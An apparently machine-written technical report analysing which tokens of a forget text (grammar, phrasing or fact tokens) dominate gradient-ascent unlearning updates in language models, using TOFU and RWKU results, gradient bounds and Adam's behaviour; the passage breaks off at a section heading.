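# Which tokens of a forget text dominate gradient-ascent unlearning updates

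## Gradient ascent on a forget text, one token at a time

Machine unlearning removes chosen information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A person may ask a company to delete private details that its language model can recite, or a publisher may object that the model reproduces a book, and retraining without those documents is far too expensive to do for each request. Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest method in use. It runs ordinary training in reverse on a forget text, a passage or question-answer pair whose content the model should no longer produce, so that the text becomes less and less probable under the model.

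Most words in a forget text do not state the information to be forgotten. A sentence that gives someone's profession also contains the person's name, a verb, some prepositions and a full stop, and gradient ascent raises the loss on all of them. Whether it removes the profession or mostly damages the model's predictions of the surrounding words depends on which tokens contribute most to the update.

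### The loss as a sum

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its confidence, $p$, is the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next.

During training, the program gives the model the true text up to each position and records the probability it assigns to the true next token, regardless of what the model would have written by itself. This is called teacher forcing. In unlearning, it means that when the program scores the last word of a forget text, the model still receives all the earlier words as input, including words it might no longer produce on its own.

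The probability of the whole text is the product of these confidences. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives the negative log-likelihood:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A token with confidence 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, while one with confidence 0.05 adds about 3.

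Ordinary training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of $L$, which raises the text's probability. Gradient ascent takes the same step with the opposite sign. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, the update is a sum of vectors, one from each token. A token's loss grows without limit as the model's confidence in it approaches zero, so the developer has to choose a stopping point through the learning rate and the number of steps.

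### Where the method came from

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They maximised the loss above on GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, using 32 sequences at a time. Each sequence had 200 tokens, which the models had memorised from the Pile, a public training corpus.

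The experimenters treat a sequence as forgotten, and stop unlearning it, once its extraction score and memorisation accuracy both fall to the average for text the model has never seen. To measure extraction, they give the model a prefix, let it continue, and count how many of the ten-token runs in the continuation also occur in the original. Memorisation accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's top guess under teacher forcing is the true token. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, extraction fell from 67.6% to 1.9% and memorisation accuracy from 92.2% to 30.4%. Average accuracy on nine language benchmarks barely changed (49.8% to 49.7%), but the dialogue score dropped from 11.5 to 8.5.

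The threshold for memorisation accuracy on that model was about 33%, which means the model correctly predicts about one token in three of a text it has never read, using grammar and context. It should therefore still be able to predict many tokens of a text it has forgotten, but the loss lowers the probability of those tokens as well as the ones it could predict only by having memorised the text.

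Unlearning more sequences at once did more damage. When Jang and colleagues unlearned 128 sequences together, general performance fell substantially at every model size, but unlearning the same 128 in four successive batches of 32 did almost no harm. The damage also depended on the kind of text: unlearning eight sequences of corporate email lowered benchmark accuracy by 0.4 points, while unlearning eight from patent backgrounds lowered it by 4.5. Jang and colleagues noted that unlearning patterned text, such as email lists and code, did less damage than unlearning plain English prose, but they did not establish why.

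The usual remedy is to train on other material at the same time. GradDiff, short for gradient difference, combines ascent on the forget text with ordinary training on a retain set, texts on which the model's behaviour should stay as it was:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}} = -\gamma\, L(\text{forget}) + \alpha\, L(\text{retain})$$

The developer minimises this sum, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set the balance between its terms. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) set both to 1 and drew one retain example for each forget example. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) tuned them on the same benchmark and settled on 0.12 for the forget term and 0.80 for the retain term, so the ascent had about a seventh of the weight of the ordinary training on retain examples. The retain term offsets the ascent more for some tokens of a forget text than for others. If another person's entry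 in the retain set contains the same stock phrase, the retain term raises the phrase's probability in the same update in which the forget term lowers it, but it does not do this for a private name.

Several papers use the label "GA" for results from runs that include a retain term, although this report calls such runs GradDiff.

### One sentence, sorted

The running example is a short item from the TOFU benchmark discussed in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026). The question is "Which genre did the Bahraini author, Aysha Al-Hashim, mostly write in?" The answer to forget is "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired."

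In the human annotation of this answer, only "Love Inspired" is marked as informative. Koh and colleagues and Yüce and colleagues both call all the other tokens structural, but this class combines words that English requires with words that the writer chose. Grammar requires "of" after "in the genre", for example, but the writer could have used "mainly" instead of "predominantly". A finer classification separates three kinds of token: structural tokens, which are fixed by grammar, the answer template or the question; wording tokens, which reflect a free choice of phrasing; and fact tokens, which state the information to forget.

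| Part of the answer | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim | structural | repeats the question |
| predominantly | wording | "mainly" or "mostly" would leave the fact unchanged |
| wrote | doubtful | follows the question's "write", but "worked" is possible |
| in the genre of | structural | answer template and grammar |
| Love Inspired | fact | answers the question |
| full stop | structural | punctuation |

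Substitution is a workable way to tell tokens that carry a fact from tokens that carry wording or template. Maini and colleagues supply reworded and falsified versions of their answers. For another invented author, the original "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" is reworded as "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and the false version ends in "Romance". The rewording can change the wording or template but has to keep the fact, which the falsification has to change.

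Some tokens are hard to classify with this test. "Bahraini" repeats the question, but the answer could have begun with another word, so as an opening token it is a free choice. After "Bahraini", "author" is nearly forced. The same happens within facts. A model that has learned the name predicts "Inspired" after "Love" with little uncertainty, and a tokenizer may split a profession such as "Optometrist" into pieces, of which only the first is really uncertain. The goal of the unlearning also matters. TOFU's goal is for a model to forget everything about an author, so the link between Aysha Al-Hashim and Bahrain is itself information to remove, even though this question gives it away. The labels therefore apply to a token in its context and for a stated target, not to a word in general.

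### Two places to test

TOFU consists of 200 fictional authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, which GPT-4 wrote from seeded attributes such as birthplace, genre and the parents' jobs. Experimenters first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them (2, 10 or 20 authors). Because the authors are fictional, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning. Experimenters can also train a second copy on only the remaining pairs, the retain set, to see how a model behaves when it was never trained on the forgotten authors. The loss covers only the answer tokens. Maini and colleagues average it over the answer's length, whereas Jang and colleagues summed it, so in TOFU each token of a long answer counts for less than each token of a short one.

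*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) selects 200 famous people whom existing models already know, but supplies no forget text. The experimenter unlearns on paragraphs about each person, either written by the model or taken from Wikipedia. The tests differ in form from these paragraphs. They consist of 2,879 direct questions, 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, and 6,984 adversarial prompts that use role play, other languages and similar tricks. Another 11,379 probes check neighbouring facts that the model should keep. Scores measure word overlap with the correct answer.

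RWKU is useful here because its training text differs from its test questions. Jin and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B, once on Wikipedia text and once on paragraphs the model had written. They also recorded the loss on stored text fragments about the person to be forgotten.

| Llama 3 8B, full fine-tuning | Loss on fragments about the person | Score on direct questions |
|---|---|---|
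| Before unlearning | 226.7 | 76.4 |
| GA on Wikipedia text | 1640.9 | 36.5 |
| GA on self-written text | 258.6 | 31.6 |

The Wikipedia run made the fragments vastly less probable, while the self-written run hardly changed their loss. Yet the model answered questions slightly better after the Wikipedia run. The fragments may closely resemble the Wikipedia paragraphs, which would explain part of the increase in loss. Even so, the loss on a text is a poor guide to whether the model has forgotten the fact in it.

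RWKU has no retrained model because it is impractical to pretrain Llama again without text about people such as Stephen King. Yüce and colleagues modify RWKU by unlearning ten people at once from Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and using ten other people as a substitute retain set.

### What the scores measure

TOFU's own measure, forget quality, asks whether the unlearned model resembles the retrained one. It starts from a truth ratio for each question $q$:

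$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The numerator averages the model's probabilities for five false answers $\hat a_i$, and the denominator is its probability for a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the true one. The exponents correct for length. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact phrasing in the training data. They define forget quality as the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether the ratios from the unlearned model and those from the retrained model could come from the same distribution. Researchers count a value above 0.05 as success because the test then finds no significant difference between the two sets of ratios.

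A p-value depends on sample size, and the 1% split has only 40 questions. In Koh and colleagues' experiments on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, the p-value before any unlearning was about $10^{-21}$ on the 10% split and about $10^{-3}$ on the 1% split, although the model had learned about the authors equally well in both cases. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality also shifts considerably depending on whether the reference answers are the originals or their paraphrases.

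Extraction strength (ES) looks at what the model writes. The experimenter gives it the question and the first $k$ tokens of the answer, and finds the smallest $k$ from which greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) reproduces the rest exactly. With $T$ tokens in the answer,

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{T}.$$

A model that generates the whole answer from the question alone has an ES of 1. Requiring an exact match is a serious weakness, as Yüce and colleagues point out. In the running example, the answer has 13 tokens if each word and the full stop count as one token. Suppose unlearning changes only the final full stop to an exclamation mark. No prefix then yields the exact remainder, so ES drops to 0 even though the model still names the genre every time. Now suppose unlearning instead removes the genre, and the model writes "Inspired" only after it is given "Love". Then $k$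 is 11 and ES is 0.15, which wrongly suggests that this model retains more of the answer than the one that still names the genre.

The worst-case paraphrase score, from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) by Naman Deep Singh and colleagues, avoids this by ignoring form. Yüce and colleagues reword each question several ways and ask the model each version twice, once alone and once preceded by question-answer pairs from the retain set. A second language model judges whether each response contains the correct answer. They keep the highest judgement, because one correct response is enough to show that the model still has the fact. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 96% of 440 responses. For the retain set, they average over the rewordings instead, to measure whether the model still answers reliably.

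They build three summary scores from these, each relative to the model before unlearning. FQ is the percentage by which the worst-case score on the forget set has dropped. RD, retain degradation, is the percentage by which the average score on the retain set has dropped. UQ, unlearning quality, is FQ minus RD, with negative values set to zero. When GradDiff was run on the 10% split of TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the worst-case score fell from 99.5 to 60.0, an FQ of 39.7. The retain score fell from 67.8 to 56.1, an RD of 17.3, so UQ was 22.4. In the same run, extraction strength on the forget set fell from 0.979 to 0.096. The model had almost stopped reciting the answers, but rewording still recovered most of the facts. This is a single run, like all the final results in that paper, but the gap is far too wide for judge error to explain.

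UQ also has a limitation, since it can be high even when a model has lost general ability. JensUn, the training method proposed in *Unlearning That Lasts*, reached a UQ of 88.3 on this test, but its win rate against the original model on general instructions fell to 11%, where 50% is parity. Yüce and colleagues therefore report general ability separately.

Their FQ differs from TOFU's forget quality, which is also abbreviated FQ. Theirs is a percentage drop that is best at 100, when no rewording recovers anything. TOFU's is a p-value that is high when the model behaves like one that never saw the data, and such a model still assigns some probability to the fact tokens. On the 10% split, Koh and colleagues measured an average fact-token probability of 0.957 before unlearning and 0.415 in the retrained model. Teacher forcing probably accounts for much of that 0.415, since it supplies the first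 piece of a name and leaves the model to finish it. A method that drove these probabilities to zero would overshoot TOFU's target, but their FQ would not penalise it.

### Four senses of "dominate"

Claims about which tokens dominate an update can refer to different quantities, and these come apart even in a sentence of 13 tokens. The plainest is the largest single gradient: the token whose own vector is longest. Suppose "Love" and "Inspired" each contribute a vector five times as long as that of any other token. Between them they have 10 units of length, and the other eleven tokens have 11. The fact tokens then have the largest single gradients, and the rest of the sentence has the largest total share. (Adding lengths is a simplification, since vectors that point in opposite directions cancel.)

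Both of these describe one step. Taking the same sum across every update shows which tokens have the largest share over the whole run. These can differ from the tokens that dominate a single step, because the size of a token's gradient changes as the probability the model assigns to it falls.

The remaining sense of "dominate" is having the largest effect on behaviour, meaning what the model says or gets wrong afterwards. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate this effect. Its G-effect is the dot product of the unlearning objective's gradient and the gradient of a performance measure on chosen data, so a large unlearning gradient at right angles to the performance gradient has a G-effect of zero. For gradient ascent on the 5% split of TOFU, over about 60 steps with Llama 2 7B, the G-effect on the forget set fell to around $-3.5 \times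 10^5$, with the extreme values between steps 20 and 40, and then returned towards zero. The curve for data the model should have kept was similar in shape and scale. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the small late values as recovery, because the harm accumulates and most of it has happened by then.

The dot product was computed for whole objectives, but the gradient ascent objective is a sum over tokens, so the dot product is also a sum of per-token terms. A structural token could in principle contribute the largest gradient by norm to the update without changing the answer to a reworded question.

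## How much each token contributes to the first update

When unlearning begins, the model usually predicts most tokens of the forget text with near certainty. A token's gradient shrinks as the model assigns it a higher probability, so a function word that the model predicts almost perfectly adds very little to the first update. Wu and Zhou (2026) argue in *Unlearning What Matters* that gradient ascent puts the same pressure on punctuation and articles as on the tokens that carry the knowledge. This is true of the loss, where every token has the same coefficient, but not of the gradient.

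### The gradient at the logits

The last layer of a language model outputs one number, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits $z_j$ and divides each result by their sum, which gives the probabilities $q_j$. If $y$ is the token that actually comes next, its confidence is $p = q_y$, and

$$\log p = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Differentiating $z_y$ gives 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others. Differentiating the logarithm of the sum with respect to $z_j$ gives $q_j$. Together,

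$$\nabla_z \log p = e_y - q,$$

where $e_y$ is the one-hot vector, with a 1 at the actual token and 0 everywhere else, and $q$ is the predicted distribution.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, and after "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim" the model gave "predominantly" a probability of 0.60, "mainly" 0.25 and "mostly" 0.15. The gradient is then $(0.40, -0.25, -0.15)$. Gradient ascent on the loss subtracts a multiple of this vector, which lowers the logit of "predominantly" and raises the logits of the other two words in proportion to their current probabilities.

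Adding up the absolute values gives the L1 norm:

$$\|e_y - q\|_1 = (1-p) + \sum_{j \neq y} q_j = 2(1-p).$$

At a confidence of 0.60 this is 0.80, and at 0.995 it is 0.01. The ordinary length, or L2 norm, also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the alternatives. For a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove that

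$$\sqrt{\tfrac{N}{N-1}}\,(1-p) \;\le\; \|e_y - q\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,(1-p).$$

The L2 norm is smallest when all alternatives are equally probable and largest when a single alternative has all the remaining probability. With a vocabulary of many thousands, these bounds are about $1-p$ and $1.41(1-p)$, so $1-p$ is enough for most comparisons between tokens.

When the model is nearly certain of the actual token, a small change in that token's logit barely changes its softmax probability. Lowering the logit by 0.01 reduces a probability of 0.60 to about 0.5976, but a probability of 0.995 only to about 0.99495.

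Wang and colleagues write each token's term in the same gradient as $\frac{1}{p}\nabla p$. Since $\nabla_z p = p(e_y - q)$, the $p$ cancels and the term is again $e_y - q$. Looking at $1/p$ alone is misleading because it is 1.005 at a confidence of 0.995 and 1.11 at 0.90, so confident tokens seem to get almost equal weight. Wang and colleagues use this factor to explain why gradient ascent goes too far on tokens whose confidence has already fallen. Wu and Zhou cite that analysis as evidence of excessive unlearning on high-confidence tokens, which is nearly the reverse.

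Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) describe the same property in *GAW-PO*, a paper on preference training, where a model learns to favour one response over another. They wanted a single gradient to represent the whole preferred response, but a plain sum would mostly represent the few tokens to which the model assigned low probability. Unlike ordinary gradient ascent, their method therefore divides each token's gradient by $2(1-p)$ before adding it, where $p$ is the token's probability.

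### The running example with numbers

The answer "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired." has 15 tokens if the tokenizer splits "Al-Hashim" into "Al", a hyphen and "Hashim". If "wrote", a doubtful case, counts as structural, the answer has twelve structural tokens, two fact tokens and one wording token. The confidences below are invented for illustration, and tokens of the same kind share one value.

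| Kind | Tokens | Invented confidence | $1-p$ per token | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 12 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 9% |
| Fact | 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 30% |
| Wording | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 61% |

The word "predominantly" contributes twice as much as the two fact tokens together, and more than six times as much as all the grammar and template tokens combined. The gradient is large wherever the model gives the actual token a low probability, which can happen with a choice between synonyms as easily as with a fact such as a genre.

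Fairly small changes in the token probabilities can change part of this ranking. If the structural tokens had a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.995, they would contribute 0.24 and overtake the facts. Fact tokens may also start above 0.90. At the average of 0.957 that Koh and colleagues measured, two fact tokens would contribute only about 0.09. There is some support for ranking facts above structure. Yüce and colleagues found that high confidence identifies annotated fact tokens less well than chance, so fact tokens tend to be among the lower-probability tokens of an answer.

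The wording figure is the least reliable of the three. Fine-tuning on TOFU teaches a model the exact phrasing of each answer along with the fact, and if the model had learned to predict "predominantly" with probability 0.97, that token would contribute only 0.03. None of the studies discussed here reports average confidences for wording tokens separately.

Measured confidences support the general picture of many near-certain tokens and a few uncertain ones. Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, fine-tuned LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, on TOFU and recorded its confidence at 7,211 positions in the forget set before unlearning. The mean confidence was 0.960, with 92.2% of positions above 0.9 and 77.2% above 0.99.

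These figures limit how much each group of positions can contribute to the total. The average of $1-p$ is 0.040. Positions with $p$ above 0.99 contribute at most 0.01 each, so they account for no more than about a fifth of the total, even though they make up more than three quarters of the text. The 7.8% of positions with $p$ at or below 0.9 must account for more than half. However, LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens using the text on both sides. A model that reads only from left to right has less context and may well be less certain. Garber and Tirer also do not sort the positions into facts, grammar and phrasing.

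### From logits to parameters

An update changes the model's parameters $\theta$, and the logits change only as a result. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = J^\top (e_y - q),$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the derivative of every logit at that position with respect to every parameter. Two tokens with the same confidence have equally long gradients at the logits (up to the factor of 1.41), but they have different matrices $J$ because they stand in different contexts. The layers below the logits can therefore stretch one token's gradient more than another's.

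Yang and colleagues bound how much. They assume that each layer is differentiable and that its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, has singular values between two positive constants. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. If $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the activations at some layer, the bounds are

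$$C\,|w|\sqrt{\tfrac{N}{N-1}}\,(1-p) \;\le\; \|\delta\| \;\le\; D\,|w|\sqrt{2}\,(1-p).$$

Here $w$ is the token's coefficient in the objective, and its absolute value is 1 for a summed gradient-ascent loss. $C$ is the product of the smallest stretch factors of all the layers between that activation and the logits, and $D$ is the product of their largest stretch factors.

The upper bound shows that the main conclusion holds at every layer, with the gradient approaching zero as confidence approaches 1. It does not guarantee the ranking in the table. Suppose each of 32 layers can shrink or stretch a vector by at most 10%. Together, the layers could multiply its length by anything between about 0.03 and 21, and these limits differ by a factor of more than 600. The logit gradients of the wording token and a structural token differ only by a factor of about 80, so the bounds would allow the structural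 token to have the longer gradient at the bottom of such a network. This matters because Wang and colleagues found that the harm from gradient ascent, as estimated by their G-effect, was much greater in layers 1 to 11 of Llama 2 7B than in the middle and upper layers.

The lower bound also has a problem at the output matrix, which maps the final hidden vector of a few thousand numbers to logits for a vocabulary many times as large. In the backward pass, the transposed matrix maps the logit gradient to a much shorter vector, so some non-zero gradients become zero even when the smallest singular value is positive. A token can therefore have a large $1-p$ and still send only a small gradient to the layers below.

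The size of this effect follows from the rows of the output matrix. Each vocabulary token $j$ has a row $u_j$, and the gradient with respect to the final hidden vector $h$ is

$$\nabla_h \log p = (1-p)\,(u_y - \bar u),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average row of the alternatives, weighted by their probabilities. The factor $1-p$ is still there, but the distance between the actual token's row and those of its competitors now multiplies it. If "predominantly" competes mainly with "mainly" and "mostly", and if near-synonyms have similar rows, this distance will be small. The wording token in the table would fall behind the two fact tokens if its distance were less than half of theirs. This is a derivation with no measurement behind it, but it is a reason to treat 61% as a high estimate for a word with close synonyms.

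Both bounds concern activations, but training changes weights. For a weight matrix that multiplies an input vector $a$, one position's gradient has length $\|\delta\|\,\|a\|$, so it also grows with the length of the input. Attention also spreads a token's gradient over earlier positions, because the token's prediction depends on them.

Measurements are therefore more persuasive than the bounds. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, sorted the tokens into four groups by probability, and found that the gradient norm over all parameters was roughly proportional to $1-p$. But the top group starts at 0.75, so it includes tokens at both 0.90 and 0.995, and the experiment does not directly compare grammar tokens with fact tokens. Reinforcement learning also differs from gradient-ascent unlearning because the model writes the training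 text itself, and the training raises some probabilities while lowering others.

Yang and colleagues then took single training steps using only some of the tokens. A step on tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed probabilities in almost the same pattern as a step on all tokens. Tokens with probabilities above 0.75 changed more when the step excluded them than when it used only them. Almost all parameters affect predictions for many tokens, so a large gradient from one position changes predictions at others. In a forget text, the gradient from "predominantly" could lower the probability of "of", even though "of" contributes almost nothing to the update. Damage to grammar after unlearning therefore does not prove that the grammatical tokens caused it.

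An experiment on TOFU suggests that gradients which vanish at the logits slow down unlearning. Garber and Tirer compared two objectives that pull the model's predictions towards those of a frozen copy that is not given the question. Both measure the gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, whose value depends on which distribution comes first. The logit gradient vanishes as the model's confidence approaches 1 if the model's own prediction comes first, but not if the frozen copy's does. With all other settings identical, one epoch reduced the mean confidence on forget tokens from 0.960 to 0.951 with the vanishing gradient and to 0.714 with the other. The comparison did not include gradient ascent, but the gradient of that method vanishes at least as fast. In the first gradient-ascent update, a memorised fact predicted with confidence 0.995 therefore contributes as little as a full stop predicted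 with the same confidence.

### Many small contributions

Structural tokens each contribute little, but a large number of them might make up for that. At the invented confidences, 20 of them contribute as much as one fact token, and 80 contribute as much as the wording token. A short TOFU answer does not contain that many, but a paragraph can. In a passage with 100 structural tokens and two fact tokens, the structural tokens would contribute 0.50 in total and the fact tokens 0.20.

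Longer passages usually also contain more free choices of phrasing, and each uncertain word contributes as much as dozens of certain ones. An experiment by Jang and colleagues gives a rough idea of the balance in memorised web text. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model's top guess was correct at 92.2% of positions, which leaves about 16 wrong guesses in a sequence of 200 tokens. Wherever the top guess is wrong, the true token has a probability of at most 0.5, so each of these positions contributes at least 0.5, or about 8 in total. If the true token had a probability of 0.995 at each of the other 184 positions, they would add 0.92. We can't tell from these figures what kinds of token the 16 were, but near-certain tokens would have to be far more numerous to dominate this sum.

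Dividing an answer's loss by its length scales every token's contribution by the same factor, so each token, including the structural ones, keeps the same share of that answer's total. But it weights tokens in shorter answers more heavily. A fact token with probability 0.90 contributes 0.10/15, or about 0.007, in a 15-token answer and 0.10/60, or about 0.002, in a 60-token answer. The wording token in the short answer contributes 0.027, which is 16 times as much as the fact token in the long one. An average over all tokens in the batch, which Yang and colleagues use in their training, avoids this imbalance because it scales every token in the batch by the same factor.

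### Gradients that point the same way

The sums so far add gradient lengths and ignore direction. This may understate the effect of structural tokens, since a batch often contains many texts with the same template, and the gradients from the shared tokens may point in similar directions. If $M$ texts each contribute a gradient of length $a$, the sum has length $Ma$ when the gradients all point the same way, but only $a\sqrt{M}$ when they are all perpendicular to one another.

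The gradients of template tokens probably align across texts. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) shows that the difference between two texts' gradients at a given position depends on how far the predicted distributions differ and on whether the target token is the same. After "in the genre", the target is "of" for every author, and the prediction is nearly the same. At the next position, the target is the genre, and both it and the prediction vary between authors. The argument also assumes that the derivatives below the logits are approximately equal when the predictions are similar.

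This example uses the invented confidences and a batch of 32 answers with the same template. It assumes that each of the twelve structural positions has its own direction, shared by all 32 answers, and that the fact tokens all point in unrelated directions. The structural tokens then add up to a vector of length 0.55 and the fact tokens to one of length 0.80. The structural vector becomes the longer one at about 67 answers. Shared direction can therefore reverse the table's comparison of structural and fact tokens, but only with large batches of very similar texts.

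Repetition also increases a phrase's contribution, and by a larger amount. The TOFU answer about Carmen Montenegro also contains "predominantly". If all 32 answers used the word and its gradients aligned, they would sum to a vector of length 12.8.

Under GradDiff, the retain term removes much of this advantage because it pushes shared stock phrases in the opposite direction. If the forget and retain terms have equal weights and both sets have the same number of examples, the small gradients of a template token with probability 0.995 cancel.

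The best evidence that shared templates matter comes from Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They took a Llama 2 7B model trained on TOFU, made it forget ten authors, and then computed the average gradient on questions asking for those authors' full names. This gradient was much more similar to the average gradient on questions about other authors' full names than to the average gradient on different questions about the forgotten authors.

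This confirms that a shared form can align gradients, but it is weak evidence about the first update because Yoon and colleagues measured the gradients after unlearning. By then the template tokens had lost much of their probability, so their $1-p$ was no longer tiny and they could influence the average gradient far more than at the start. The comparison also uses cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length, and it averages over whole datasets instead of separating tokens.

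Yoon and colleagues tracked the ratio of the average loss on template tokens to the average loss on the tokens of the author's name. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, but it settled near 1 when they reworded the questions into varied forms beforehand. Evidently, unlearning had damaged the template more than the name, partly because the phrasing was uniform.

That result is compatible with a small initial gradient on grammar, for two reasons. First, updates driven by other tokens can raise a token's loss, as the single-step experiments on Qwen showed. Second, the template class of Yoon and colleagues includes free choices of phrasing. One answer begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City" and writes out the date of birth in words, although the question gives it in figures. Another answer to the same kind of question is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa."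 A model must predict which form an answer takes, and some of the tokens that determine the form are wording tokens by the substitution test.

### What the optimizer changes

Gradient clipping does not change each token's share of the update. If the length of the whole gradient exceeds a limit, the training program multiplies the gradient by a single factor to bring it down to that limit, which shrinks every token's contribution in the same proportion.

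Adam, the optimizer in most common use, does more. It keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. At the first step, after Adam's standard correction for starting from zero, these averages are simply $g$ and $g^2$. The change in each parameter is then

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon} \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(g),$$

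where $g$ is the gradient of the objective that the program minimises, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a very small constant. A forget text that the model predicts almost perfectly produces a tiny gradient, but every parameter whose gradient is well above $\epsilon$ still moves by the full learning rate. Near certainty therefore does not make Adam's first step small, although a schedule that starts with a low learning rate can. Clipping before this step has practically no effect, because multiplying $g$ by a positive number does not change its sign.

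Adam also changes the tokens' relative shares of the update, and can raise or lower a given token's share. Many parameters receive gradients from all tokens. If the wording token contributes 0.40 to such a parameter's gradient and a structural token contributes -0.005, the total has the same sign as the wording token's contribution, and the structural token has no influence on the update. Other parameters receive almost their whole gradient from one kind of token. The row for "of" in the output matrix gets most of its gradient from positions where "of" comes next, because the model gives it hardly any probability elsewhere. Plain gradient descent would move this row about one eightieth as far as the row for "predominantly", assuming similar hidden vectors, whereas Adam moves both rows by a full step.

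Adam can thus give function words that the model predicts confidently more influence than they would get from $1-p$ alone, at least in parameters that few other tokens use. How much this matters in a whole model is unknown. Yang and colleagues' experiments do not settle it, because they used plain gradient descent for the single-step tests and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the actual training.

### Measuring the shares directly

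None of these studies measured the parameter gradient of each token in a forget text before the first update. The closest measurement is Wang and colleagues' G-effect, which covers the whole objective rather than single tokens. It starts near zero, as one would expect if confident tokens have small gradients.

The measurement would be affordable. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of one token's log-probability and $g$ the sum over all tokens. A natural definition of the token's share is

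$$s_t = \frac{g_t \cdot g}{\|g\|^2}.$$

These shares add up to 1, and a token whose gradient opposes the total has a negative share. Dutulescu and colleagues compute dot products of this kind for every token of a response in a single pass, without storing the separate gradients, using a small set of added parameters (about 160 million for a 7-billion-parameter model). Applying the method to annotated TOFU answers would show how much of the first gradient comes from facts, grammar and phrasing. For Adam, replacing $g$ in the dot product with its sign gives the expected effect of the first step on each token's log-probability.

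Without such a measurement, the case for ignoring structural tokens depends partly on an assumption. In their theorem on the benefit of selecting tokens, Wu and Zhou divide the directions in parameter space into those that remove the targeted knowledge and those that only interfere with everything else. They assume that the average gradient of each critical token lies in the first group and that of every other token in the second. If the non-critical tokens contribute most of the noise, selecting only the critical tokens improves the signal-to-noise ratio roughly in proportion to the text's length divided by the number of critical tokens.

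In their bound on the noise, each token contributes in proportion to the square of its gradient's length. If we take $1-p$ as that length, the twelve structural tokens of the running example add 0.0003 and the word "predominantly" adds 0.16. With these invented numbers, a mask that removed all the structural tokens but kept "predominantly" would leave the noise almost unchanged.

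## How the balance shifts during training, and weights that respond to it

Each gradient-ascent update changes how much every token contributes to the next one. The update lowers the model's confidence in the forget text, and a token's gradient grows as the model's confidence in that token falls.

### One token from 0.99 to 0.01

The L1 norm of a token's logit gradient is $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in the token. For a token that starts with a confidence of 0.99, the norm is 0.02. As confidence falls, the norm rises to 0.2 at 0.9, to 1 at 0.5 and to 1.98 at 0.01, which is 99 times the starting value. After that it can grow by only another 1%, but it does not shrink. Even at a confidence of one in a million, the token still adds a logit gradient of nearly maximum norm to every update, long after the model has stopped producing it.

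Ordinary training uses the same gradient with the opposite sign, so it slows down by itself. As it raises $p$, $1-p$ shrinks, so a token that the model has learned well hardly affects the next update. The loss also cannot fall below 0. Gradient ascent lowers $p$, moving it away from 1, where the gradient vanishes, and the loss it increases has no upper bound.

Suppose the token has a single competitor and gradient ascent updates the two logits directly, with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1. Each step then lowers the token's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $2\eta(1-p)$. Its probability takes a little over 500 steps to fall from 0.99 to 0.5, and fewer than 30 more to reach 0.01.

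Adam evens out much of this acceleration. With the usual settings, if a parameter's gradient becomes a hundred times larger after 30 steps, the parameter's update ten steps later is only about 1.3 times the learning rate. But Adam rescales the sum of all tokens' gradients on that parameter, so it doesn't restore the balance between tokens.

### From phrasing to facts to grammar

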